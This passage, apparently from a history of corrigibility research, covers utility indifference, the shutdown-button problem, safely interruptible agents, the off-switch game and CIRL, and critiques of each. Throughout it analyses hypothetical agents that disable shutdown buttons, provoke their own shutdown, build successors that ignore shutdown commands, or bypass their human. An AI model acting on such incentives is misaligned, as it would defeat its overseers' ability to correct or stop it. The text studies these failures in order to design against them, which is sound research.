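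The paper considered adding penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. But an agent that expects to lose by being corrected would still gain by misleading people, so the penalties would lead it to search for ways of doing so that its definition of deception does not cover. The paper argued that nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail. It compared the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread.

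In "Corrigibility" (2015), Soares and his co-authors wrote that a system would ideally understand that it might itself be flawed, but they were not close to expressing this mathematically. Arbital, a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, calls this "the hard problem of corrigibility" and describes an AI with a single, general state of mind in which it knows that it is still under construction. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2001, that an AI should treat its goals as approximations.

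The authors therefore studied a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to install such a button on a real AI using their methods, but they thought the model would show where the difficulties lie. It has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁. It might disable the button, for example, or leave it alone.
2. The programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent observes which.
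3. The agent takes a second action, *a*₂, such as carrying on or shutting down.

The agent chooses its first action by working out how likely a press is after each option and what it would do next in each case.

The programmers start with two utility functions. U<sub>N</sub> is for normal operation. It is their first attempt to say what they want, so it may be wrong. U<sub>S</sub> gives the agent a reason to shut down. The task is to combine them into one utility function, U, such that the agent

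- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent a press;
- has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

### A shutdown worth too little or too much

The simplest combination uses U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if someone does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the chess robot. If someone presses the button, obeying is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0. The chance of a press is one half, and the robot can disable the button with no utility penalty.

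| First action | If someone presses the button | If nobody does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 1 | 10 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Disables the button | Cannot happen | 10 | 10 |

The robot would obey a press, since 1 is more than 0, but it disables the button so that it never has to.

Raising the value of obedience, *c*, seems the obvious remedy. Suppose disabling the button now costs the robot one game, so that disabling it is worth 9. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5*c*, so the robot disables it only if *c* is less than 8. In the paper's general formula, the threshold is the value of normal operation after the robot interferes (9) minus *p*χ/δ, where χ is the cost of interfering (1), *p* is the chance that nobody presses the button if the robot leaves it alone (0.5), and δ is the amount by which interfering raises that chance (0.5). This gives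 the same threshold, 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 8.

If *c* is more than 10, the robot prefers to be shut down. With *c* at 20, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, but making sure somebody presses it is worth 20. The authors thought this could be very dangerous, because a robot that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

If *c* is between 8 and 10, the robot has neither incentive. The range narrows as the robot loses less utility by interfering, and if it loses none, only 10 works. In this simple model, designers can set *c* to 10, the most utility available without a press. In practice, they may not know that number when they build the robot, and it can change later. If the robot won a lottery and bought better hardware, normal operation might be worth 50, and the robot would again have a reason to disable the button.

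### A correction that adjusts itself

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's method so that the value of a shutdown keeps up with the value of normal operation. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction that depends on its first action:

f(*a*₁) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*₁] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*₁].

The first expression is the expected utility of normal operation if nobody presses the button, given the first action. Adding it compensates the agent for what it gives up by shutting down. The second is the utility the agent already expects from U<sub>S</sub> after a press. Subtracting it ensures that the agent isn't better off shut down. In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9.

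| First action | If someone presses the button | If nobody does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disables it at no cost | Cannot happen | 10 | 10 |
| Disables it at a cost of one game | Cannot happen | 9 | 9 |

The robot no longer gains anything by disabling the button, so it leaves the button alone if disabling it has any downside. It still obeys a press because the correction is the same whatever it does afterwards, so obeying is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 9 = 9. This also keeps the formula from being circular, since the correction depends on what the robot will do after a press but does not influence that choice.

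"Corrigibility" proves that the expected utility of any first action equals the U<sub>N</sub> the agent would expect from it if nobody pressed the button. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent therefore acts exactly like a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser that believes nobody will.

The formula works only if the first action leaves some chance that nobody presses the button. If the robot makes a press certain, there are no cases without a press to average over, so the correction is undefined. Armstrong identified this problem in 2010, but the condition is missing from the 2015 theorems. Disabling the button doesn't cause this problem, because the correction only matters after a press.

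### The failures that the authors found

An agent with this correction obeys a working button but has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and fixing it would lose the chess robot a hundredth of a game, the robot leaves the wire alone, because a broken button does not reduce its expected utility.

The same indifference extends to anything the agent builds. The paper gives the example of an AI that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The AI could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but it would not do so if this caused it the slightest inconvenience. Suppose the chess robot builds a helper, and making the helper obey shutdown commands would lose the robot 0.01 of a game. The robot would not accept that loss, even though U<sub>S</sub> gives a value of −1,000 to a shutdown in which the helper keeps running.

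| Helper | U<sub>N</sub> without a press | U<sub>S</sub> after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores shutdown commands | 10 | −1,000 | 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 | 10 |
| Obeys shutdown commands | 9.99 | 1 | 9.99 − 1 = 8.99 | 9.99 |

Because the correction cancels the loss of 1,000, the robot builds the helper that ignores shutdown commands to save a hundredth of a game. It provably does this however small the saving and however bad the resulting shutdown.

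In *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, a LessWrong thread about Armstrong's report, a commenter predicted that the hard part would be getting an AI to extend the mechanism to its successors. Armstrong replied that an AI indifferent to being blown up would have no reason to make its successors care about being blown up. That is true, but the AI would also have no reason to put any effort into making them indifferent, and leaving out the mechanism might be easier.

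The other failure concerns bad news. Suppose someone tosses a coin, and U<sub>N</sub> gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can either watch or build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

| First action | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 10, no press | 0, no press | 5 |
| Builds the arm | 10, no press | Press, with compensation that brings the total to 10 | 10 |

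Once the arm is in place, the button is pressed only after tails. The expected utility without a press is therefore 10, and the agent receives that much in compensation when the coin lands tails. So it builds the arm, even though the arm does not make heads more likely. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised one decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the authors saw a resemblance. An agent that couldn't build an arm might commit to doing something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that people would shut it down. If people tended to shut it down after what it considered good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

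A commenter had raised almost the same objection to Armstrong's forum post. He imagined being indifferent to his own death, buying a lottery ticket and arranging for someone to kill him if it lost. Armstrong answered that his method compares only worlds with the same history up to the quantum measurement. By then the ticket has lost in all of them, so the compensation is only what survival with a losing ticket would be worth. The commenter agreed that this resolved his objection.

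The answer does not work for the 2015 model, which replaces the quantum measurement with a button press. The correction depends only on the agent's first action, so it can compensate the agent for a press after tails with the utility of an uninterrupted game after heads. The button is more realistic than a quantum measurement, since people's reasons for pressing it can depend on almost anything, but this opens the loophole Armstrong had closed. He took part in both discussions, so at least one of the paper's four authors knew the objection before they wrote it.

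Soares and colleagues thought an agent might avoid the coin problem if it reasoned about what its actions would cause rather than what they would be evidence for. They were less hopeful that it would build obedient successors. An agent that behaves exactly like a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser until someone presses the button will not sacrifice any U<sub>N</sub> to make its successors obedient, so two of the five conditions conflict. Requiring obedience above all else would not help, because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids the failure with successors, according to the paper, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

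*Corrigibility* also acknowledged that it had assumed away the difficulty of writing U<sub>S</sub>. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, stopping its machines at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work first could keep parts of the AI running for days. The paper concluded that nobody had a solution even to this small problem, and that solving it might require an agent that does not maximise utility.

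### The sources of the problem, the method and the word

Soares and colleagues cite Omohundro, Bostrom's 2012 article and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on global risk for the claim that agents try to preserve their goals. They cite Omohundro again for the incentive to prevent shutdown. They take the term "treacherous turn" from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, using it for an AI that cooperates only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

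*Corrigibility*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, does not cite his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), where he had discussed both goal preservation and cooperation with programmers. Someone who relied on the paper's reference list would date the problem to 2008, seven years too late.

The list also leaves out Armstrong's 2010 report. For the compensating term, the authors cite his forthcoming paper for the same workshop, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). It considers agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may manipulate the learning process, because its present values give it a reason to influence its future ones. Armstrong's solution is to make the agent indifferent, which extends his earlier method from an agent's destruction to changes in its values.

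Yudkowsky was still thinking about human control in 2012, when he replied to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that an AI could be a tool that gives advice, as Google Maps does, and takes no action itself. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might choose its explanations for their effect on the user, a danger similar to the one addressed by the 2015 ban on manipulation. He added that he had thought a good deal about what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

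According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky planned in October 2013 to write up several unsolved Friendly AI problems soon, perhaps starting with a draft on Facebook. In May 2014 he asked on Facebook for a name for the concept that became corrigibility. Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos on AI safety, suggested "Corrigible Reasoning", based on the dictionary meaning of corrigible, "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". The paper *Corrigibility* also uses the phrase "corrigible reasoning".

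Years later Yudkowsky remembered coining the word "corrigibility" himself, possibly at a MIRI workshop. After someone found the Facebook comment, he agreed that Miles had invented it, but he distinguished the name from the concept, which people at MIRI had already been discussing. His mistake is a small example of the forgetting that Merton described. The comment also shows that the authors had the idea at least five months before they released the paper.

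The paper does not explain how Armstrong came to work with the MIRI researchers. They probably worked together because its central construction is a variation on his method. He already had links to them, having written for LessWrong and thanked the institute for its help with his study of AI predictions. People outside the two institutes also knew his method. In a forum comment, *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, someone tried to explain it with a paperclip maximiser that compares making 1,000 paperclips before its operators kill it with making 999 and surviving.

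MIRI announced corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The full set of conditions was new, but not everything in the paper was. Armstrong had already defined indifference to destruction and proved that his method achieves it. Commenters had asked whether an indifferent AI might blow itself up for no particular reason, and whether it would pass the mechanism on. Soares and colleagues replaced the random measurement with a button that people control, stated the five conditions together, and proved that a natural version of the best available method does not satisfy them. This made the formal problem new, though its premise came from Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and its main technique came from Armstrong. Two of the four authors were continuing their own earlier work, so the paper belongs to a lineage and is not a separate discovery.

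### Safely Interruptible Agents

In 2016 Armstrong returned to the subject with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such an agent may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward, even if it began with no plan to resist shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, whereas the 2015 paper assumed that U<sub>N</sub> might be wrong.

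In their example, a warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry in a box, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets nothing. If each trip counts as one job, going out is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns from the shutdowns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

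Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. When a person presses the button, the agent follows a different rule for choosing actions, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, what it learns approaches the best behaviour for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. The agent must keep exploring to learn, so a press does not always work at first, but the probability that it works rises towards 1 over time.

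Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action in each situation and revise the estimate after every step. Q-learning bases the revision on the best action available next, while Sarsa bases it on the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is an interruption.

Suppose a person interrupts the warehouse robot on half its trips, and consider only the reward for the next box. Q-learning assigns going out a value of 1, because the best action outside is to carry in the box. Sarsa assigns it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by updating its estimates with an action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.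 The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action infinitely often.

The proof about Sarsa uses an agent that halves a reward's value for each step it has to wait. Without interruptions, its best plan earns 1 at every step and is worth 2 in total. If people interrupt it at least half the time in one of its two situations, that plan is worth no more than 1.75. Staying in the other situation, where nobody can interrupt it, earns 0.9 at every step and is worth 1.8. The agent therefore learns to avoid the situation where people can interrupt it, as Omohundro would have predicted.

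Orseau and Armstrong also considered an ideal agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They proved that designers could make it safely interruptible, and offered this as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. The result shows that a highly capable agent need not resist, but it is compatible with what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because Omohundro had said that designers could counteract the drives, and this agent was designed not to take interruptions into account.

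An agent that ignores interruptions also fails to prepare for them. If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, it would help if the robot finished its task or put down what it was carrying beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong thought that preparing for interruptions might require a completely different solution. The agent in "Corrigibility" has a related weakness. It acts as if nobody will press the button and makes no effort to ensure its machines can stop safely.

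Orseau and Armstrong explicitly acknowledge the earlier work. They call Armstrong's compensatory rewards a first attempt at their problem and say that Soares and his co-authors used the idea. Their reference list mistakenly gives Armstrong's 2015 workshop paper the title of his 2010 report, "Utility indifference", so a reader could easily date the method five years too late. Armstrong listed both Oxford and MIRI as affiliations on his paper with Orseau, and MIRI called him a research associate when it announced the paper. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) presented the work as a collaboration between Oxford academics and DeepMind.

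*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) classed the problem as part of corrigibility seen from a machine-learning perspective. In his summary of the method, the agent should update after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Described this way, the method closely resembles the compensating term of 2010. The proofs about learning algorithms were new, and Orseau had worked on ideal learning agents before. But DeepMind's part in the paper is not evidence that another laboratory had found the problem independently, because Armstrong had been working on it for six years.

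## The off-switch game, 2014–2017

Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave a robot an incentive to keep its off switch working, in "The Off-Switch Game", which they released in 2016 and published in 2017 at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The robot's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, so it treats a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad.

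### The model

The robot has a plan that would be worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows this value but can't simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value of *U*. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait, telling the human its plan and letting her decide.

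| What the robot does | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | 0 | *U* |

These numbers are the human's utility, and the robot's goal is to make that utility as high as possible.

Suppose the human always makes the choice that is better for her. She approves the plan if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so waiting gives her the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). Its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without her help, the robot can get E[*U*] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so the best it can do is max(E[*U*], 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

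E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

For example, the chess robot plans to enter its owner in a tournament. It estimates a 0.6 chance that she would enjoy this, worth 10, and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it, worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, she will block the plan when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that she prevents.

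The argument still works if the robot is confident. If it is 99% sure that she would enjoy the tournament, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. But a robot that is completely certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting, and if the human might make a mistake, it prefers to decide for itself.

The result also depends on the human's choice carrying information about *U*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that lightning switches the robot off while it waits. Waiting is then worth half of 2, which is less than acting is worth. A robot that regards the human's choice as equally random never strictly prefers to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to the indifference that Soares and colleagues had found.

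This helps explain how the two groups could disagree about uncertainty. The agent that Soares and colleagues imagined isn't sure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it is certain that it should produce satisfaction. It would learn nothing about which drug works better from a press of the switch, so it has no reason to allow one. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only if a press could reduce that uncertainty.

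### Human mistakes

Let *e* be the probability that the owner makes the wrong choice, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. The robot's guess that she would enjoy the tournament has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, so the robot should let her decide only if she is less likely to be wrong.

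Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

They then modelled a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She approves the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β is 0 for a perfect decision-maker and grows as her choices become more random. If β is 10, she makes the wrong choice about 27% of the time when the plan is worth 10 or −10. Waiting is worth about 3.3 and acting 2, so the robot waits. If the plan is worth only 1 or −1, she is wrong about 48% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.125 and acting 0.2, so the robot acts without waiting.

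For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain from waiting is

σ²*R* − |μ|*C*.

*R* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve as *U* increases. *C* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if her decisions were random, and the first is what it gains because they depend on *U*. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when her decisions follow *U* more closely.

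Too much uncertainty can make a robot less useful, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot sold to customers with different preferences, each of whom gave it a rough indication of what they wanted. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

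Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected to the normal distribution and the formula for mistakes, which they thought unrealistic. They also pointed out that game theory assumes rational players, so they treated a person who errs 20% of the time as a rational person who has a 20% chance of wanting the exact opposite. The two behave identically, and the second fits the standard theory.

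Their version works for any belief about *U* and allows different error rates for good and bad plans. If the owner blocks a good plan with probability *b* and approves a bad one with probability *a*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *b*) − 4*a*. An owner who approves everything makes waiting worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by asking. An owner who never approves a bad plan but blocks 30% of good ones makes waiting worth 4.2. These results extend the original analysis without overturning it.

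Asking may also take up the human's time. If each question lowers the payoff by *k* and the human always decides perfectly, asking is worth 6 − *k*, and the robot should ask only if *k* is below 4. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main result depends on assuming that her feedback does not lower the payoff.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The off-switch game is a small case of a more general model by the same four people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows.

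The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had described in a 1998 paper. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, and the inverse method searches for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. For example, someone who makes coffee every morning probably values coffee.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in letting a robot learn human goals this way and pursue them. First, the robot might want coffee for itself instead of wanting the person to have it. They fixed this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward. Second, the method assumes that a person behaves as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot where the spare filters are.

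Their example of teaching involves paperclips and staples. A human makes two items, then a robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot may then conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair therefore does best when she takes into account what the robot will learn from her choice. In a simulation of a robot learning to navigate, demonstrations chosen to teach led to better results than demonstrations chosen only for the highest immediate reward.

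*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a limit on robots that use the plain inverse method. An action may be the only best choice under one goal and one of two equally good choices under another. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a woman wants only staples and that she doesn't care whether she gets staples or paperclips. She makes staples. She would always do this if she wanted only staples, and half the time if she didn't care, so the robot's confidence that she wants only staples rises from one half to two thirds. However rational she is, that choice cannot raise it further. She could do better by teaching the robot, but only if the robot expects her to teach.

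### Errors in the robot's model

The proof that waiting is never worse assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people most need an off switch when a designer has made a mistake, and that mistake may be in the robot's beliefs.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. A robot with this fault believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human could tell it about her wishes would change its choice, and it ignores her instructions.

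The fault and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. Giving the human an off switch doesn't improve this, because the faulty robot ignores a shutdown command for the same reason.

Carey found that a switch the robot is built to obey does help. The human asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But the advantage disappears if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a properly working robot switch itself off. Carey also tried a simple version of utility indifference. It worked if the robot lost slightly by avoiding the switch, and failed if the robot could gain slightly by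 reusing the switch's parts.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which Carey accepted for robots with correct beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the model as a subject for future work. Their best reply would be to make the robot consider that its own program might contain a sign error, so that it would again learn something from a shutdown command. Carey answered that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning about every possible world and set of values is far too demanding. Designers would use approximations, which may also contain errors.

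He therefore wanted a small shutdown module that people could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the program was wrong. He thought such a system could be described within the CIRL framework. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts his point that badly specified uncertainty can leave a system incorrigible.

Hadfield-Menell had studied a related error in 2017 with Smitha Milli and others. He described the work in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), another of Russell's doctoral students. In each round, a person tells a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot may take any of them. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that weighs each order does better than one that always obeys. Irrelevant features in the model do little harm, since the robot eventually learns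 to ignore them. But if the model leaves out features that the person cares about, the robot can become confidently wrong, and if enough are missing, it may disobey even the first order.

Milli and her co-authors suggested that the robot obey for a fixed number of rounds and check how well its model predicts the orders. If the model predicts them badly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey described a robot that would pass this check and still fail, because it cannot tell a good action from a bad one and has a single label for both. It sees the person order "the action" every time, predicts this perfectly, and then performs the bad one forever, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

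### A robot that has learned enough

Filan also argued that a robot that keeps learning from a person will eventually have learned all it can about what the person wants. After that, it learns nothing new when the person presses the switch, and it is in much the same position as the agents that Soares and colleagues studied. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

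The formula for a normal distribution shows how quickly the incentive can fade. Suppose the robot expects the plan to be worth 2 on average and the human never makes a mistake.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.0085 |

The robot's gain from waiting for the human is never negative, but a small chance of human error can outweigh it. If the human makes a random mistake 1% of the time, a robot whose estimate of the action's value has a standard deviation of 1 loses about 0.02 from those mistakes. That is more than it gains by waiting, so it acts on its own. With a standard deviation of 10, it loses about 0.08 from the same error rate but still waits.

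One reply is that the robot should stop deferring at this point, because if it really knows what she wants, pressing the switch is a mistake by her own standards. Hadfield-Menell thought a self-driving car might sometimes do better by acting on its best guess than by waiting for a passenger to work out what is happening on the road. Filan worried about this "calculated deference" because the robot could be wrong about what people want, and some mistakes can't be undone.

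Hadfield-Menell answered that it depends on how well the designers have identified what matters. If they have done this well, calculated deference is better. If not, the robot should start with a much wider range of possible goals, which would take longer to narrow down and would keep it obedient for a long initial period. But designers may not know that they have left something out.

There are also reasons to think that a robot would not learn everything. According to the 2016 analysis, even a robot that knows someone's preferences exactly may lack a fact about the world that she knows, so her pressing the off switch could still warn it of a disaster. Hadfield-Menell also argued that because people have to spend time and effort working out what they want, it would be best for them to leave the robot with some uncertainty about their goals. Removing all of it would not be worth the effort.

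These replies make it less likely that a robot will run out of things to learn, but it can still stop deferring too early. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. And when a person appears to act irrationally, the robot may be unable to tell whether she has made a mistake or cares about something missing from its model. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that in some cases behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two.

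### Private information

In the original game, the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), since a powerful AI might know a great deal that people do not. They found that a robot may then bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

Their example is an AI that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion program it has obtained is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

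| Operating system | Value of running the old program | Value of running the modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she cannot tell which program it would run. On version 1.0 she refuses, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. On version 2.0 she agrees and gets 2 on average. The overall average is 1.

They can do better if the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the modern one. The old program is worth 1 on average. When the AI does ask, she can infer from the question that the program is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and gets 5 on version 2.0, an average of 2.5. The overall average is now 1.75.

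Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer if it observes nothing relevant beyond what the human observes. If the human observes nothing beyond what the AI does, the AI never needs to defer. When each observes something the other doesn't, some seemingly sensible precautions may lead the AI to defer less often. These include giving the human more information, giving the AI less, and letting them exchange a limited number of messages. If either can tell the other everything, the better-informed one can make the decision.

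The AI in this example bypasses the human for her own benefit, under a policy she would agree to in advance. But someone watching it run a program without permission could not easily tell it from an AI that had stopped caring about her approval. Russell was a co-author, so this criticism came from the same research centre as the original game.

### What Russell's group knew

Russell had encountered the earlier arguments before he worked on the off-switch game. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig mentions Omohundro's chess program, Minsky's Riemann example and Yudkowsky's advice on designing a Friendly AI. Either author could have written the passage, but Russell shared responsibility for it as a coauthor.

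Russell knew Bostrom's work by early 2014. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he thought Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applied both to machines with goals written by programmers and to machines taught by reward. He recommended consulting Bostrom. He was also on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

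In the same conversation, Russell said that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed a retreat for about a dozen researchers and expected them to need a few years afterwards to publish a framework and get useful results. He was therefore looking for a formal treatment of AI risk before Soares and colleagues released *Corrigibility*. GiveWell's notes don't mention inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had worked on since the 1990s.

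Galef (2014) reported in *November 2014 Newsletter* that Russell had joined a discussion about "The Myth of AI" on the website Edge. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he thought the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and others remained largely unchallenged. He wanted AI researchers to aim for systems provably aligned with human values.

Contacts between the groups increased over the next two years. Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed the open letter reproduced in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*. Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters in *February 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that the letter cited several of MIRI's papers and that Elon Musk had given $10 million for the kind of research it described. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar 2016) lists a recommended grant of $342,727 from the Future of Life Institute for Russell's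 project on learning human preferences from observation. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016) gives examples of useful research. Russell's co-author Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

The closest documented contact came in the summer of 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes a series of talks that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held at MIRI's offices in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June. Russell gave the opening keynote and discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell spoke on corrigibility, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported that his and Russell's work had inspired much discussion. In its September newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed Hadfield-Menell's talk as "The Off-Switch" and reported a $5.6 million grant from the Open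 Philanthropy Project for Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The colloquium probably came too late to give the Berkeley group the basic idea, since Hadfield-Menell arrived with a talk about it. People at MIRI could still have influenced the final version. They also took part in the criticism that followed, since MIRI funded Carey's research and Soares commented on his drafts.

### The sources of the problem and the solution

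"The Off-Switch Game" cites Omohundro and Soares and colleagues but not Bostrom. The general CIRL paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose, but cites neither Omohundro nor Soares and colleagues. Someone who read only one of the two papers would therefore miss some of the earlier work the group knew. The paperclips in the office-supplies example are probably also a reference to Bostrom.

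Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors did not find the shutdown problem independently. He told Filan in an interview that Soares and colleagues' work on corrigibility had inspired the paper, and that he and his co-authors wanted to translate some of that work's ideas into their own framework. They were also responding to what Russell heard when he gave talks to AI researchers. Listeners kept saying that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. Russell thought they were missing an obvious point about incentives, and the group wanted to show it mathematically.

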